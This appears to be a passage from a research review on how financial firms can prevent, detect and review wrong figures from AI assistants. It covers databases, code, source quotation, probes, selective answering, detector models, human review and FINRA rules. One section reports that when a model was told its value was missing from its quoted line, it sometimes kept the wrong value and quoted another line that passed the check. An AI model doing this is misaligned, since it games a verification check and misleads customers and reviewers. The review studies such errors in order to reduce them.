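A firm can reduce wrong figures with its current model by using ordinary software for some of the steps. A database can supply the figure, a program can do the arithmetic, and a simple check can reject an answer that has no source. Each design prevents some errors but not others. The table gives examples from the invented company, whose EBITDA was $210 million in 2025 and $180 million in 2024, and whose revenue grew by 13.6%.

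| Design | A wrong answer it prevents | A wrong answer that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Query a structured database | EBITDA of 210 dollars, from a missed "in millions" | EBITDA of 180 million, from a query for the wrong year |
| Restrict answers to approved data | Interest of 42 million, which is not in the data | Another company's EBITDA |
| Have the model write code for the arithmetic | Growth of 16.3%, from faulty division | Growth of 12.0%, from the wrong base |
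| Require a quoted source line | EBITDA of 223 million, which no line contains | EBITDA of 180 million, which is on the quoted line |
| Let the model reason at length | Some misread columns and units | Other misread columns and units |

### The data-to-answer framework of 2023

*Hallucination-minimized Data-to-answer Framework for Financial Decision-makers* (Roychowdhury, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) describes an early chatbot, built at the consulting firm Accenture, that combined several of these ideas. Models of the time were poor at reading tables and at arithmetic, so software did much of both in advance. It turned each table into passages of two to ten sentences. Some passages stated the figures, some gave simple results such as which region had the highest value, and some described trends and forecasts that other programs had calculated.

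The system sorted each user question into one of nine types, selected up to 20 matching passages and put them into a prompt written for that type. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages or say that it could not answer.

The system then ran six pass-or-fail checks on each answer. One tested whether every number in the answer appeared in the passages. Others compared the answer's measures, places and periods with those in the question and the passages, or looked for contradictions such as an "increase" with a negative number. An answer that passed at least five checks got a "high" confidence label. That rule is too lenient, because an answer with an invented number could fail only the number check and still get the label.

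On 356,000 prepared questions, GPT-3 gave numbers that were missing from the passages less than 10% of the time, but its answers failed the checks on measures, places and periods more than 20% of the time. Even in 2023, a model given the right data seems to have mislabelled figures more often than it invented them. Roychowdhury and colleagues report confidence scores above 90%, but these are based on passed checks rather than agreement with an answer key. *ERATTA* (2024), a later system that cites the framework, retrieves the relevant part of a table instead of prepared sentences.

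### Querying a database instead of reading a page

A structured database labels each figure with its company, item, period and unit, as XBRL tags do, so the model only has to request the right entry.

In *FinRetrieval*, a January 2026 paper, two employees of the data company Daloopa measured how much this helps. Agents answered 500 questions, each asking for a single number, about companies in 41 countries. All the agents could search the web, and some could also use three tools that query Daloopa's database. These tools find the company, list the figures available for it, and return the value for a chosen period. The researchers tested four models in 14 configurations, with and without the database tools and an extended reasoning mode. The table gives the accuracy with reasoning switched on for the three models tested both with and without the database tools.

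| Model | Web search only | Web search and database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |

Claude's gain of 71 points overstates the value of a database. Claude's search tool returned only short extracts, while the other two models could open whole pages and PDFs. Without the database, Claude also gave up on 55% of the questions after finding relevant information. The gains of 21 points for Gemini and 18 for GPT-5.2 are better estimates of that value.

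Even those gains may be overstated, because the answer key came from the same database that the tools queried. If Daloopa had miscopied a figure from a filing, an agent that repeated the error would have been marked correct. The test also left out the roughly 9% of entries that nobody had checked or that Daloopa had calculated itself, though an assistant in real use might return them.

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with the database and reasoning, failed 46 questions. Confusion over periods caused 29 of the failures. Nine came from choosing the wrong item, such as gross instead of net production. One came from a wrong sign, and seven came from other mistakes. Scale errors do not appear as a category.

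Many of the period errors happened because the agent and the database labelled the same period differently. One question was about a fiscal year that ran from April 2022 to March 2023. Daloopa files that year under 2022, but the agent requested 2023 and got revenue for the wrong year. Forecasts led to similar errors because Daloopa files them under the date of the announcement. When asked for the low end of a revenue forecast that the software company Domo made in March 2021, agents often looked under the quarter the forecast was about and found $60 million, from a later announcement, instead of $56.5 million.

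Accuracy was about 96% for companies whose fiscal year ends in December but 64.7% for those whose year ends in March, though only 17 questions concerned the March group. *FinRetrieval* argues that explaining the labels in the tools' instructions could prevent most of the remaining errors. This is plausible and easy to try, but the experiment did not test it.

A database also contains only what someone has entered. It may hold a company's reported EBITDA but not the special definition in a loan agreement, and it won't contain a customer's scanned statement. To get those, a model still has to read the document.

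### Restricting answers to approved data

A model can query a database by writing its own SQL, the standard language for databases, or by choosing from a short list of queries that staff have already tested. *FinAI Data Assistant* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the second kind for share prices and company accounts. The model picks a query and fills in details such as the company and dates. The system completed every task in the paper's tests, such as listing Nvidia's last ten closing prices. Models that wrote their own SQL failed some of the tasks, cost more and took longer.

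The tasks were routine requests, so the perfect score is weak evidence about harder ones. A system with a fixed list of queries must decline any question they don't cover. A tested query can also return the wrong figure if it is run for 2024 instead of 2025, because both years are valid inputs.

*FinVeriQA*, a study of a prototype financial assistant, shows that supplying the data can prevent wrong figures. The study asked Mistral-7B, a small model, for the current prices of ten shares. When the model answered from memory, its prices were wrong by 210% on average, and two of them matched prices from before the companies split their shares. When it received a live quote, it copied all ten prices exactly.

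The same study shows that an answer can be wrong even when all its numbers match approved data. Every number in the prototype's answers had to match notes that a Python program had calculated. In November 2026, the researchers asked how Nvidia's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. The assistant replied that revenue was 7.10 billion dollars, up 7.6%, and every number passed the check. But the figures were for AMD, another chipmaker, and came from a sample file that the developers had not yet replaced. The answer also omitted the margins. To prevent such errors, the check would have to compare the company and period in the notes with those in the question, and confirm that the answer covers everything the user asked.

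### Letting code do the arithmetic

A model can write code that contains the inputs and the formula, and a computer then does the calculation. For the invented company's revenue growth, the code would be (1250 − 1100) / 1100. Running code prevents faulty arithmetic but not a wrong input or formula. A program that divides by 1250 instead of 1100 runs without an error message and returns 12.0%.

Small models benefit most from using code for calculations. On the 100 calculations in *FinVeriQA*, Ministral 3 8B got 72% right without code. OpenAI's gpt-5 attempted the first 50 and got 49 right. Python scored 100%, but only because *FinVeriQA* used Python to calculate the answer key from the same inputs. For simple sums with the inputs supplied, code therefore prevents only an occasional mistake by a strong model.

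The gains are larger when a model must also find the inputs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap*, asked models for 14 financial measures from each of 95 annual reports by Chinese liquor companies. They compared three methods: answering directly, writing out the reasoning in words, and listing the inputs and formulas before turning them into code. The table shows the accuracy of the largest Qwen model they tested, Qwen3-235B.

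| Task | Direct answer | Reasoning in words | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one figure | 92.6% | 92.6% | 90.5% |
| Calculate from one statement | 64.3% | 74.6% | 79.7% |
| Combine two statements | 6.9% | 29.3% | 42.7% |

Code helped most with the hardest calculations, but the model still got more than half of them wrong. To work out how many days a company holds its inventory, for example, a model needs the cost of goods sold from one statement and two years' inventory balances from another. Even with code, no model got this calculation right more than 25.3% of the time. Smaller models also did worse at simple lookups when they used code. Qwen3-32B copied the right figure 92.6% of the time when it reasoned in words but only 68.4% when it wrote code. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest using code only for complex questions.

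Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, report that code cut arithmetic errors from 208 to 25 on the 1,147 test questions of FinQA, an older benchmark. Based on their percentages, total wrong answers fell from about 536 to 266, so other kinds of error fell too, and code probably wasn't the only cause. The new system also had a better retriever, which Shu and colleagues trained on near misses, such as the same item for another year. This training raised the share of relevant passages among the top five results from 72.6% to 82.3%. In the new system, extracting the wrong data replaced arithmetic as the largest source of error.

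Other studies show a similar shift. *FinanceReasoning* paired DeepSeek-R1, which worked out the solution, with a second model that turned it into code. This corrected 91.7% of the calculation errors but raised overall accuracy only from 83.2% to 87.8%. *CIFQA* (2026) uses calculation programs that developers have written in advance, so the model cannot write a faulty formula, but the system can perform only the calculations its developers foresaw. The remaining errors come from extracting the wrong inputs or choosing the wrong program.

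### Requiring a quoted source line

If a model must quote the text where it found a figure, software can check whether the quoted words appear on the page. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested this requirement in November 2026 with Filing-Evidence, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about 90 recent 10-K and 10-Q reports from 45 large US companies. The reference answers came from the companies' own XBRL tags. The test covered ten open models from ten developers, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, which matters to firms that want to keep documents on their own computers.

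Each question named a company, an item and a period, and came with three pages. For 875 questions, one page contained the answer, one was next to it in the filing and one was chosen at random. For the other 125, the figure was on none of the pages, and the right response was "not found". Otherwise the model had to give the value, its scale, the page and the exact line containing the number. An automatic checker accepted an answer if it met four conditions:

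1. The answer was in the required format.
2. The cited page was one of the three supplied.
3. The quoted text appeared word for word on that page.
4. The value appeared in the quoted text.

An answer counted as accurate only if it was right and passed all four checks. On the answerable questions, accuracy ranged from 17.1% for OLMo-3-7B to 82.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Pooled across the ten models, accuracy was 79.2% for current figures in the main statements, but 46.0% for segment figures and 41.4% for numbers in prose.

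Nandula defines a confident-wrong answer as a wrong value for an answerable question that passes every check. The ten models gave 944 of these in the basic test, at rates ranging from 36 per 1,000 questions for Qwen3.5-9B to 151 for Phi-4. They also invented answers to unanswerable questions, and 73 of those passed. Together, these errors made up about 16% of all the answers that passed, and about 5% of those from Qwen3.5-9B.

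The 944 confident-wrong answers fall into three groups.

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong scale or unit | 57% |
| Another column or period on the right line | 30% |
| Wrong item | 13% |

One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months ended September 30, 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", but took the number from the neighbouring column. It answered minus 2,874 million dollars instead of 3,145 million. The answer passed all four checks because the quoted line was genuine and contained the digits 2,874.

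The checker could not have caught this, because the meaning of a number in a table depends on its row, its column heading and the note that gives the units, and a quoted line usually supplies only the row. The invented company's line "EBITDA | 210 | 180" would support either figure, and it does not show whether they are in dollars or millions of dollars. Quotation therefore works well against fabricated figures but does little to prevent misread ones.

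Some details of the test affect how far these results apply. The benchmark does not grade signs, so a loss of 12 million reported as a gain of 12 million would count as correct. An AI assistant reviewed samples of the questions, and Nandula did not check them all. For 30 answerable questions, the page did not state the units, but excluding them lowers the share of scale errors only to 54%. Larger models may make a different mix of errors, but the finding that a genuine quotation can accompany a wrong figure doesn't depend on model size.

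### Retrying after a failed check

If an answer fails the check, the system can give the model the reason and let it try again. In Filing-Evidence, this raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points. It could not reduce the number of confident-wrong answers for any model, because those answers had passed the check and only answers that failed got a second try.

Retrying sometimes increased the number of confident-wrong answers. When told that its value is missing from the line it quoted, a model can correct the value, or it can keep the wrong value and quote another line that contains it. Confident-wrong answers increased for seven of the ten models, and for four of them the increase was too large to attribute to chance. With Phi-4, retrying produced 31 more correct answers and 16 more confident-wrong ones. If the system had discarded the rejected answers instead, an analyst would have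 had to look up all 47 figures. Retrying is worthwhile in this case only if a wrong figure does less than about twice as much harm as a right one does good, and in a loan test a wrong figure usually does far more harm than that. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, gained 15 correct answers and no confident-wrong ones, so a firm should test retrying on the model it plans to use.

### Letting the model reason at length

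Many models can write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. In Filing-Evidence, this reduced wrong figures, while retrying did not. The table shows the five ranked models that have a reasoning mode. The basic setting for gpt-oss-20b already includes some reasoning because it cannot be switched off.

| Model | Accuracy, basic | Accuracy, reasoning | Confident-wrong per 1,000, basic | Confident-wrong per 1,000, reasoning |
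|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 74.6% | 36 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 80.7% | 112 | 56 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% | 81.3% | 64 | 38 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% | 82.3% | 110 | 61 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% | 54.4% | 105 | 72 |

Confident-wrong answers fell for all five models, although the drop for Nemotron could be due to chance. Reasoning probably helps because it lets a model match the number to its heading and units before it answers, but Nandula did not test this.

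Qwen3.5-9B lost accuracy because its reasoning often ran too long. It reached the limit of 8,192 tokens on 180 questions and gave no usable answer to 88 of them. On the answerable questions it finished, its accuracy was 85.1% with reasoning and 84.4% without. A missing answer usually does a bank less harm than a wrong one, so the reasoning mode may still be the better choice.

Reasoning also takes time and money. The models in Filing-Evidence generated 8 to 67 times as much text with reasoning as without it. In *FinRetrieval*, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy with the database from 80.2% to 89.2%, but it also raised the median response time from about 10 seconds to 31. Claude Opus 4.5 gained only 2.8 points, perhaps because it already searched the database more thoroughly without reasoning.

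### What a stronger check would quote

Nandula proposes that the model should also quote the column heading and the note that gives the units. For the invented company's EBITDA, it would quote the row "EBITDA | 210 | 180", the heading "2025" and the note "in millions of dollars". Software could then apply the note to the figure and reject an answer of "210 dollars".

These quotations alone would not catch a number taken from the wrong column. A model could quote all three correctly and still answer 180 million. The software also has to confirm that the model's number is under the quoted heading, so it needs each cell's position in the original table. If a parser has already flattened the table or attached a heading to the wrong column, the check will repeat the parser's error.

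Citing a figure's position in the table also helps people check it. *FinGround* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which 24 financial analysts strongly preferred citations that named the table, row and column to citations of a whole paragraph. They could check the more precise citations in seconds instead of minutes. The invented company's growth of 13.6% does not appear in its accounts, so a calculated figure like this needs a precise citation for every input, plus the formula.

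The check should also use the original filing, not the copy that the model received. *FinVeriQA* tested this by changing one number in each of 60 passages from company filings and asking Mistral-7B a question that depended on it. A check against the altered passage caught 35% of the resulting errors, while a check against the original caught 77%. The 77% is a best case, because the researchers already knew which passage contained the answer, and a working system would have to find it.

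For filings with XBRL tags, software can compare the answer directly with the tagged value, unit and period, or query the tags to get the answer itself. Quoting individual table cells is most useful for documents without tags, such as loan agreements and account statements.

### Errors that remain in a combined system

An assistant can combine these designs by sending lookups to a database, calculations to a program and questions about untagged documents to a model that must quote its source. The assistant then needs a way to choose where each question goes, and a wrong choice can produce a wrong answer even if every other part works. In *FinVeriQA*, a small model built for this task chose correctly for 51 of 60 questions, while Mistral-7B chose correctly for 31. Mistral sent a question about AMD's current share price to the part of the system that handles company accounts, and gave a 97%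 probability that this was correct.

Misunderstood questions are harder to prevent through system design. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) examined AI agents' spreadsheets that had a wrong final calculation. Among the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of these failures came from misreading or poor professional judgement, and 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. One question asked how much cash had moved through a company's share capital accounts. The answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the balance of those accounts, 933.6 million. They could have taken that figure from a database, added it up correctly with a program and quoted its source, and the answer would still have been wrong.

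## Can a wrong figure be caught before someone relies on it?

Even a well-designed assistant will sometimes give a wrong figure. Suppose it takes the invented company's 2025 EBITDA from the 2024 column and answers 180 million dollars instead of 210 million. The line it quotes is genuine, so the answer passes a quotation check. The system can still look for other signs of an error before anyone sees the answer, and withhold it or send it to a reviewer if it finds any.

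### Signs that an answer may be wrong

| Signal | How to obtain it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Record how probable each token was when the model wrote it | None |
| The model's own verdict | Show the model its answer and ask whether it is true or false | One more pass through the model |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Several more answers |
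| A probe | Run a simple classifier on the model's internal activations | Almost none, but it needs access to the model itself |
| A second model | Ask another model whether the source supports the answer | At least one call to that model |
| A human reviewer | Have someone compare the answer with the source | About a minute for one figure |

A low probability for the digits "180" suggests that the model could easily have written another figure. A high probability is less informative because it only measures how well the digits fit the preceding text. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that the likelihood of the tokens is not the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct. If a model has matched a row to the wrong heading, "180" may be by far the most likely continuation even though it is the wrong figure.

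Having the model judge its own answer and checking whether repeated tries agree are both ways of asking the model again. They work when errors are random, because another try may produce 210 million, but fail when the model misreads the table the same way every time.

A probe relies on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Wang took the activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and averaged them over the tokens of the answer. This gives a list of a few thousand numbers, *h*. The probe's score is

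σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A program finds the weights by training on answers already marked right or wrong. In use, the probe receives only the activations, never the correct answer.

### Eight matching answers can all be wrong

In July 2026, Wang compared most of these signals on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each question came with an excerpt from a company filing. The model had to find one to three values and calculate a figure from them, such as a growth rate, without a calculator. About 6,100 questions came from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA.

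Wang then had the models answer every question they had got wrong, and a sample of those they had got right, eight more times. Wang counted the original answer as confident if all eight new answers matched it. The table shows the results for FinQA.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, all answers | 30.1% | 31.9% | 39.9% |
| Share of answers that were confident | 82% | 72% | 36% |
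| Wrong, confident answers only | 23% | 20% | 15% |

About 62% of Qwen's errors were confident, so a firm that reviewed only the answers that varied would miss most of the model's errors. With Llama, the firm would miss only about 13% of the errors but would have to review 64% of the answers.

Wang compared the signals using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a signal can have a high AUROC even if its scores are useless as probabilities.

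| Signal (AUROC on FinQA) | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All answers** | | | |
| Token probabilities | 0.605 | 0.651 | 0.705 |
| Own verdict | 0.692 | 0.657 | 0.703 |
| Agreement | 0.651 | 0.724 | 0.820 |
| Probe | 0.786 | 0.776 | 0.764 |
| **Confident answers only** | | | |
| Better of token probabilities and own verdict | 0.615 | 0.624 | 0.550 |
| Probe | 0.766 | 0.755 | 0.701 |

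Agreement was the best signal for Llama, whose answers often varied, but a weak one for Qwen. Agreement cannot rank confident answers, and token probabilities and the model's own verdict were not much better than chance on them. The probe lost little of its accuracy on these answers. Wang also trained a classifier on the token probabilities and the model's verdict, and it reached at most 0.646 on confident answers, so the probe's lead doesn't come only from training on marked answers.

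Some of the probe's success, however, has nothing to do with what the model has learned. In a pilot, a probe trained on a copy of Qwen with random weights still reached 0.625 by picking up on surface features of the text, so a fair baseline is about 0.63 rather than 0.5. Wang also tested a probe on the activations just before the model began its answer, and it scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident answers. Much of the signal was therefore available before the model wrote anything. A system could use this earlier probe to send risky questions straight to an analyst.

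The probe's advantage was largest for wrong signs and for errors in which the model had the right inputs but calculated the wrong result. Running code would prevent some of these calculation errors without the probe. The advantage was smaller when the model had used the wrong inputs, such as a figure from another year, and there was no consistent advantage for scale errors. Scale errors made up only 3% to 4% of the confident errors, but Wang's grading rule is lenient about scale and counted some of them as correct.

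The evidence from TAT-QA is weaker. Each model gave only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers, and for two of the three the probe's lead could be due to chance. When a probe was trained on one test and used on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the signals that need little or no extra computation. A bank would probably have to train a probe on its own documents, using a large set of answers that people or software had already marked.

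Wang tested no model above 9 billion parameters and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the study does not show how often larger models are confidently wrong, or whether a probe would find their errors as easily. A leading model with reasoning and a calculator would make far fewer mistakes on these questions, but the remaining mistakes might be harder to detect. Firms that use a model through a provider's service can't read its activations, so they can only check token probabilities, ask the model whether its answer is correct, or ask the question several times and compare the answers.

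### Reviewing the most suspect fifth

A firm that cannot check every answer can rank answers by a signal of likely error and review the ones most likely to be wrong. Qwen got 30.1 of every 100 FinQA questions wrong. The table shows what happens if reviewers check 20 of every 100 answers and correct every error they see.

| Which 20 answers they review | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
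| Chosen at random | 6.0 | 24.1 |
| Ranked by the model's own verdict | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| Ranked by the probe | 13.5 | 16.6 |

The probe catches 45% of the errors, more than twice as many as a random selection. About two-thirds of the answers it flags are wrong, so reviewers waste little time on correct ones. But about 17 answers in 100 stay wrong, all among the 80 that nobody reviewed, so a customer who receives one of those 80 has about a 21% chance of getting a wrong figure.

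Each successive batch of 10 answers reviewed contains fewer errors, with about 8 in the first, 5 in the second and 4 in the third. Reviewing 30 answers in 100 would still leave between 12 and 13 wrong.

Confident errors are harder to find. Reviewing the 20% of answers the probe ranked most suspect caught 40% of Qwen's confident errors, compared with 23% when answers were ranked by Qwen's own verdict. For Llama, the probe caught more of the confident errors than the trained combination of token probabilities and verdict did, but its ranking was no better overall.

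The same detection rate would leave far fewer wrong answers if the model were more accurate. If a system were wrong on 4% of questions and a signal found 45% of its errors in the most suspect fifth of answers, correcting those errors would leave 2.2% of all answers wrong. This assumes the signal works as well on rare errors as it did on Qwen's frequent ones, which nobody has shown.

### Answering fewer questions

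If no reviewer is available, the assistant can withhold its most suspect answers. Researchers call this selective prediction, or selective answering. As *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains, the system calculates an uncertainty score for each answer and abstains if the score is above a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

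coverage = questions answered / questions asked

selective error rate = wrong answers given / questions answered

A stricter threshold usually lowers both coverage and the selective error rate. If Qwen withheld the 20 answers in every 100 that the probe ranked as most suspect, its coverage would be 80% and its selective error rate would fall from 30% to 16.6/80, or 21%. Users would receive the same 16.6 wrong answers as with perfect review, but 20 users would get no answer, including six or seven whose answer would have been right.

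An error rate means little without the coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers. If each of Wang's models answered only when all its tries agreed, Llama would answer 36% of questions and get 15% of those wrong, the lowest error rate among the models. Qwen would answer 82% and get 23% of those wrong. To find out which is better, a tester has to tighten Qwen's threshold until it also answers 36%, then compare the error rates. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing models at matched coverage in this way.

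How much selective answering helps depends on the task and on the signal used to decide which answers to withhold. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested small models on multiple-choice questions. When Qwen-7B withheld a fifth of its answers on the science test ARC-Challenge, its error rate on the rest was 36.9% using average token probability as the signal and 27.1% using its own verdict on each answer. At an error rate of 10%, it could answer 46.3% of the questions using its verdict, but only 0.9% using the average probability.

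On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, using the model's verdict reduced the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%. Using the total probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no extra computation, reduced it to 37.5%. Neither test involves financial tables, so a firm would have to compare the signals on its own questions.

The firm also has to choose the threshold using questions whose answers it knows, and the threshold may stop working when the questions change. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets its thresholds on a separate set of questions but does not claim that the error rate will hold if the data change. A threshold chosen on 10-K reports with two columns of figures might let through many more errors on account statements with twelve columns.

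### A second model as checker

Another model can compare the answer with the page it came from. Researchers call such a model a detector and test it on answers they have labelled as supported or unsupported. In use, the detector has the question, the page and the assistant's answer, but not the correct answer. A test that supplies the correct answer is much easier, because the detector only has to check whether the two answers differ.

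*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) pairs questions about US filings with correct and hallucinated answers. The detector receives the filing text and one answer, and has to decide whether the text supports the answer. The texts range from about 500 to 30,000 tokens. Ji and colleagues found that models without special training had severe difficulty with long texts, and that fine-tuning open models on PHANTOM helped.

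A company blog post by Thrift (2026), *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, summarises the scores. They use F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated, with recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

According to Thrift, Qwen3-30B scored 0.882 with reasoning and 0.848 without, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B did only slightly better than guessing. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score, 0.916, but it had also written the answers. In *FRED*, however, a small model trained to find errors that researchers had inserted into financial answers outperformed OpenAI's o3.

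In PHANTOM, answer length also unintentionally helps reveal which answers are hallucinated. Chen and colleagues found in November 2026 that the hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words, while at least half of the correct answers have 25 or fewer. A program that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the hallucinations and pass at least half of the correct answers. On the 15,443 pairs, it would be right at least 75% of the time without checking a filing. A good score on PHANTOM may partly reflect answer length, which would not help catch a wrong figure in an answer as short as "180 million dollars".

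Chen and colleagues then had a model write nine kinds of new hallucinations and measured how many a detector missed. The table shows six of the nine kinds.

| Type of hallucination | Missed |
|---|---|
| Regulatory | 5.3% |
| Numerical | 6.8% |
| Temporal | 11.1% |
| Entity, such as a wrong company or person | 17.6% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| General, in the style of PHANTOM | 46.8% |

The detector was better at catching small edits, such as one changed number, than answers that were far from the correct one. That is encouraging for tables, but a number that a model changed on request may be easier to spot than a real figure from the neighbouring column. The results are also not entirely consistent, because the detector misses 11.1% of temporal hallucinations in one part of the paper but has 100% accuracy on them in another.

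This detector was 80.2% accurate, but flagging every answer would have scored higher, because about 89% of the answers in the test were hallucinated. Chen and colleagues do not state clearly whether it received the correct answers. Their improved, two-stage detector reached 95.6%, and they instructed it to compare each answer with the correct one. A bank could not expect the same result on live questions, because it would not have the correct answers to supply.

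In March 2026, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali ran a more realistic test in *FinReflectKG*. They gave six kinds of detector the filing page, the question and the answer to be checked, but not the correct answer. The 755 examples came from the 10-K reports of 57 large US companies, and people had labelled 68% of the answers as supported. The best detector, the large model Qwen3-235B, had an F1 of 0.863 for identifying supported answers. A detector that approved every answer would have an F1 of 0.81, because its precision would be 0.68 and its recall 1.

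The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, is a fairer measure for such a lopsided test. Qwen3-235B scored 0.505. That may be slightly too high, because Kumar and colleagues chose each detector's threshold on the same examples they used to score it. But their labels could also lower a good detector's score, because an answer that matched the page still counted as hallucinated if a supporting fact extracted by software was wrong.

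Kumar and colleagues also gave the detectors these extracted facts, such as a company's sales growth for a given year. Some of the facts were wrong, most often about the period, and Qwen3-235B's score fell from 0.505 to 0.205. The models tended to rely on the neatly structured facts more than on the text of the filing. Adding unchecked evidence can therefore make a detector perform worse.

*FinGround* (April 2026) breaks an answer into individual claims and checks each one against evidence retrieved from the filing, without access to the correct answer. For a calculated figure, it identifies the formula from a library of 47, finds the inputs in the table and repeats the calculation. On 1,200 answers, it had a precision of 92.7%, a recall of 90.2% and an F1 of 0.914.

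Recall fell to 71.4% on 50 claims whose values were wrong by no more than 5%. Errors this small can reverse the result of the earlier loan test. *FinGround* recommends that people check every number when small errors matter.

Catching an error is also easier than repairing it. When *FinGround* rewrote claims it had rejected, about 4% of the rewrites contained a new mistake, such as saying that a margin had improved by 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.1. A mode that only flags or removes the claim avoids introducing such mistakes.

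None of these tests covers a full conversation, in which a customer may follow a question about 2025 with "and the year before?". Cho and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks do too little to test for errors caused by an assistant losing track of earlier questions and answers.

### How well do people catch the errors?

Human review is usually the last safeguard. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested people on a task similar to checking a financial table. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for a particular year and category, labeled as coming from an AI, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, using mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table.

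| Error in the figure | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right figure for another year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that breaks a reporting rule | 31% |

Participants missed nearly a quarter of the misread figures even though the right table was on the screen. They did far worse when they had to understand the reporting rules shown below each table, such as one requiring the figure to cover the whole company. They could also be too suspicious. Only 21% accepted one correct figure that required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

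Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was worth only £0.75 or because people were already trying. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Those who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, so a firm might get better results if reviewers could flag a figure with one click and leave the correction to someone else.

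The participants were not finance professionals, and an analyst who knows the company may do better. But the participants also had more reason than usual to expect errors, because four of the last seven figures were wrong, a far higher share than someone reviewing a good assistant's answers would see.

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that this bias persists with new AI tools and varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. One of the report's main examples is the experiment by Beck and colleagues, so the report and the experiment are not independent evidence.

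*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did work that matched their jobs. This is some reason to expect a bank's own analysts to do better, although few of the studies resemble checking a long list of figures before a deadline. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that compulsory checks can become a formality and can even make reviewers more attached to a mistaken first view.

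Reviewers need to see what might be wrong. In *FinGround*'s trial, analysts most valued a message that showed the source's figure beside the answer's, such as $4.2 billion beside $4.8 billion. Over 1,847 questions, the analysts reported 27 errors that the system had missed, more than half of them involving calculated figures. The true number is probably higher, because nobody counted the errors that the analysts also missed.

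The earlier calculation for Qwen assumed that reviewers correct every error they see. If they instead caught 77% of the 13.5 errors among the 20 most suspect answers, as Beck's participants did with misread figures, they would correct about 10. Nearly 20 answers in every 100 would then stay wrong, rather than 17.

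## What do regulators require of assistants that serve customers?

The main financial regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom set no minimum accuracy for assistants that answer customers' questions. Neither does the European Union's AI Act, nor the guidelines that Singapore's central bank has proposed. Firms must instead obey general rules against misleading customers, and supervisors look at whether firms' testing and monitoring are proportionate to the harm a wrong answer could do.

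### US brokerage firms

The rules of FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, are technology-neutral, as Debevoise explains. They apply to a statement whether a person or a program wrote it, so a firm remains responsible for what it tells customers when it uses generative AI.

FINRA's Rule 2210 prohibits false or misleading statements in communications with the public. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. Suppose a broker's assistant tells a customer that a company's 2025 EBITDA was $180 million when it was $210 million. That statement is false, and Rule 2210 has no exception for assistants that are usually right. But one wrong answer does not prove that the firm's supervision was unreasonable. A firm that had tested whether its assistant confused neighbouring columns, kept a record of the answer and corrected it within hours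 would have a much better defence than a firm that had done no testing.

Rule 2210 also generally requires a senior employee to approve a message in advance if it will reach more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm can review messages that reach fewer investors afterwards. An assistant writes each answer on request, so nobody can approve it in advance without making the customer wait. A reply to one customer seems to qualify for later review, but it is less clear whether advance approval is needed if 26 customers ask for the same company's EBITDA within 30 days and all get the same sentence.

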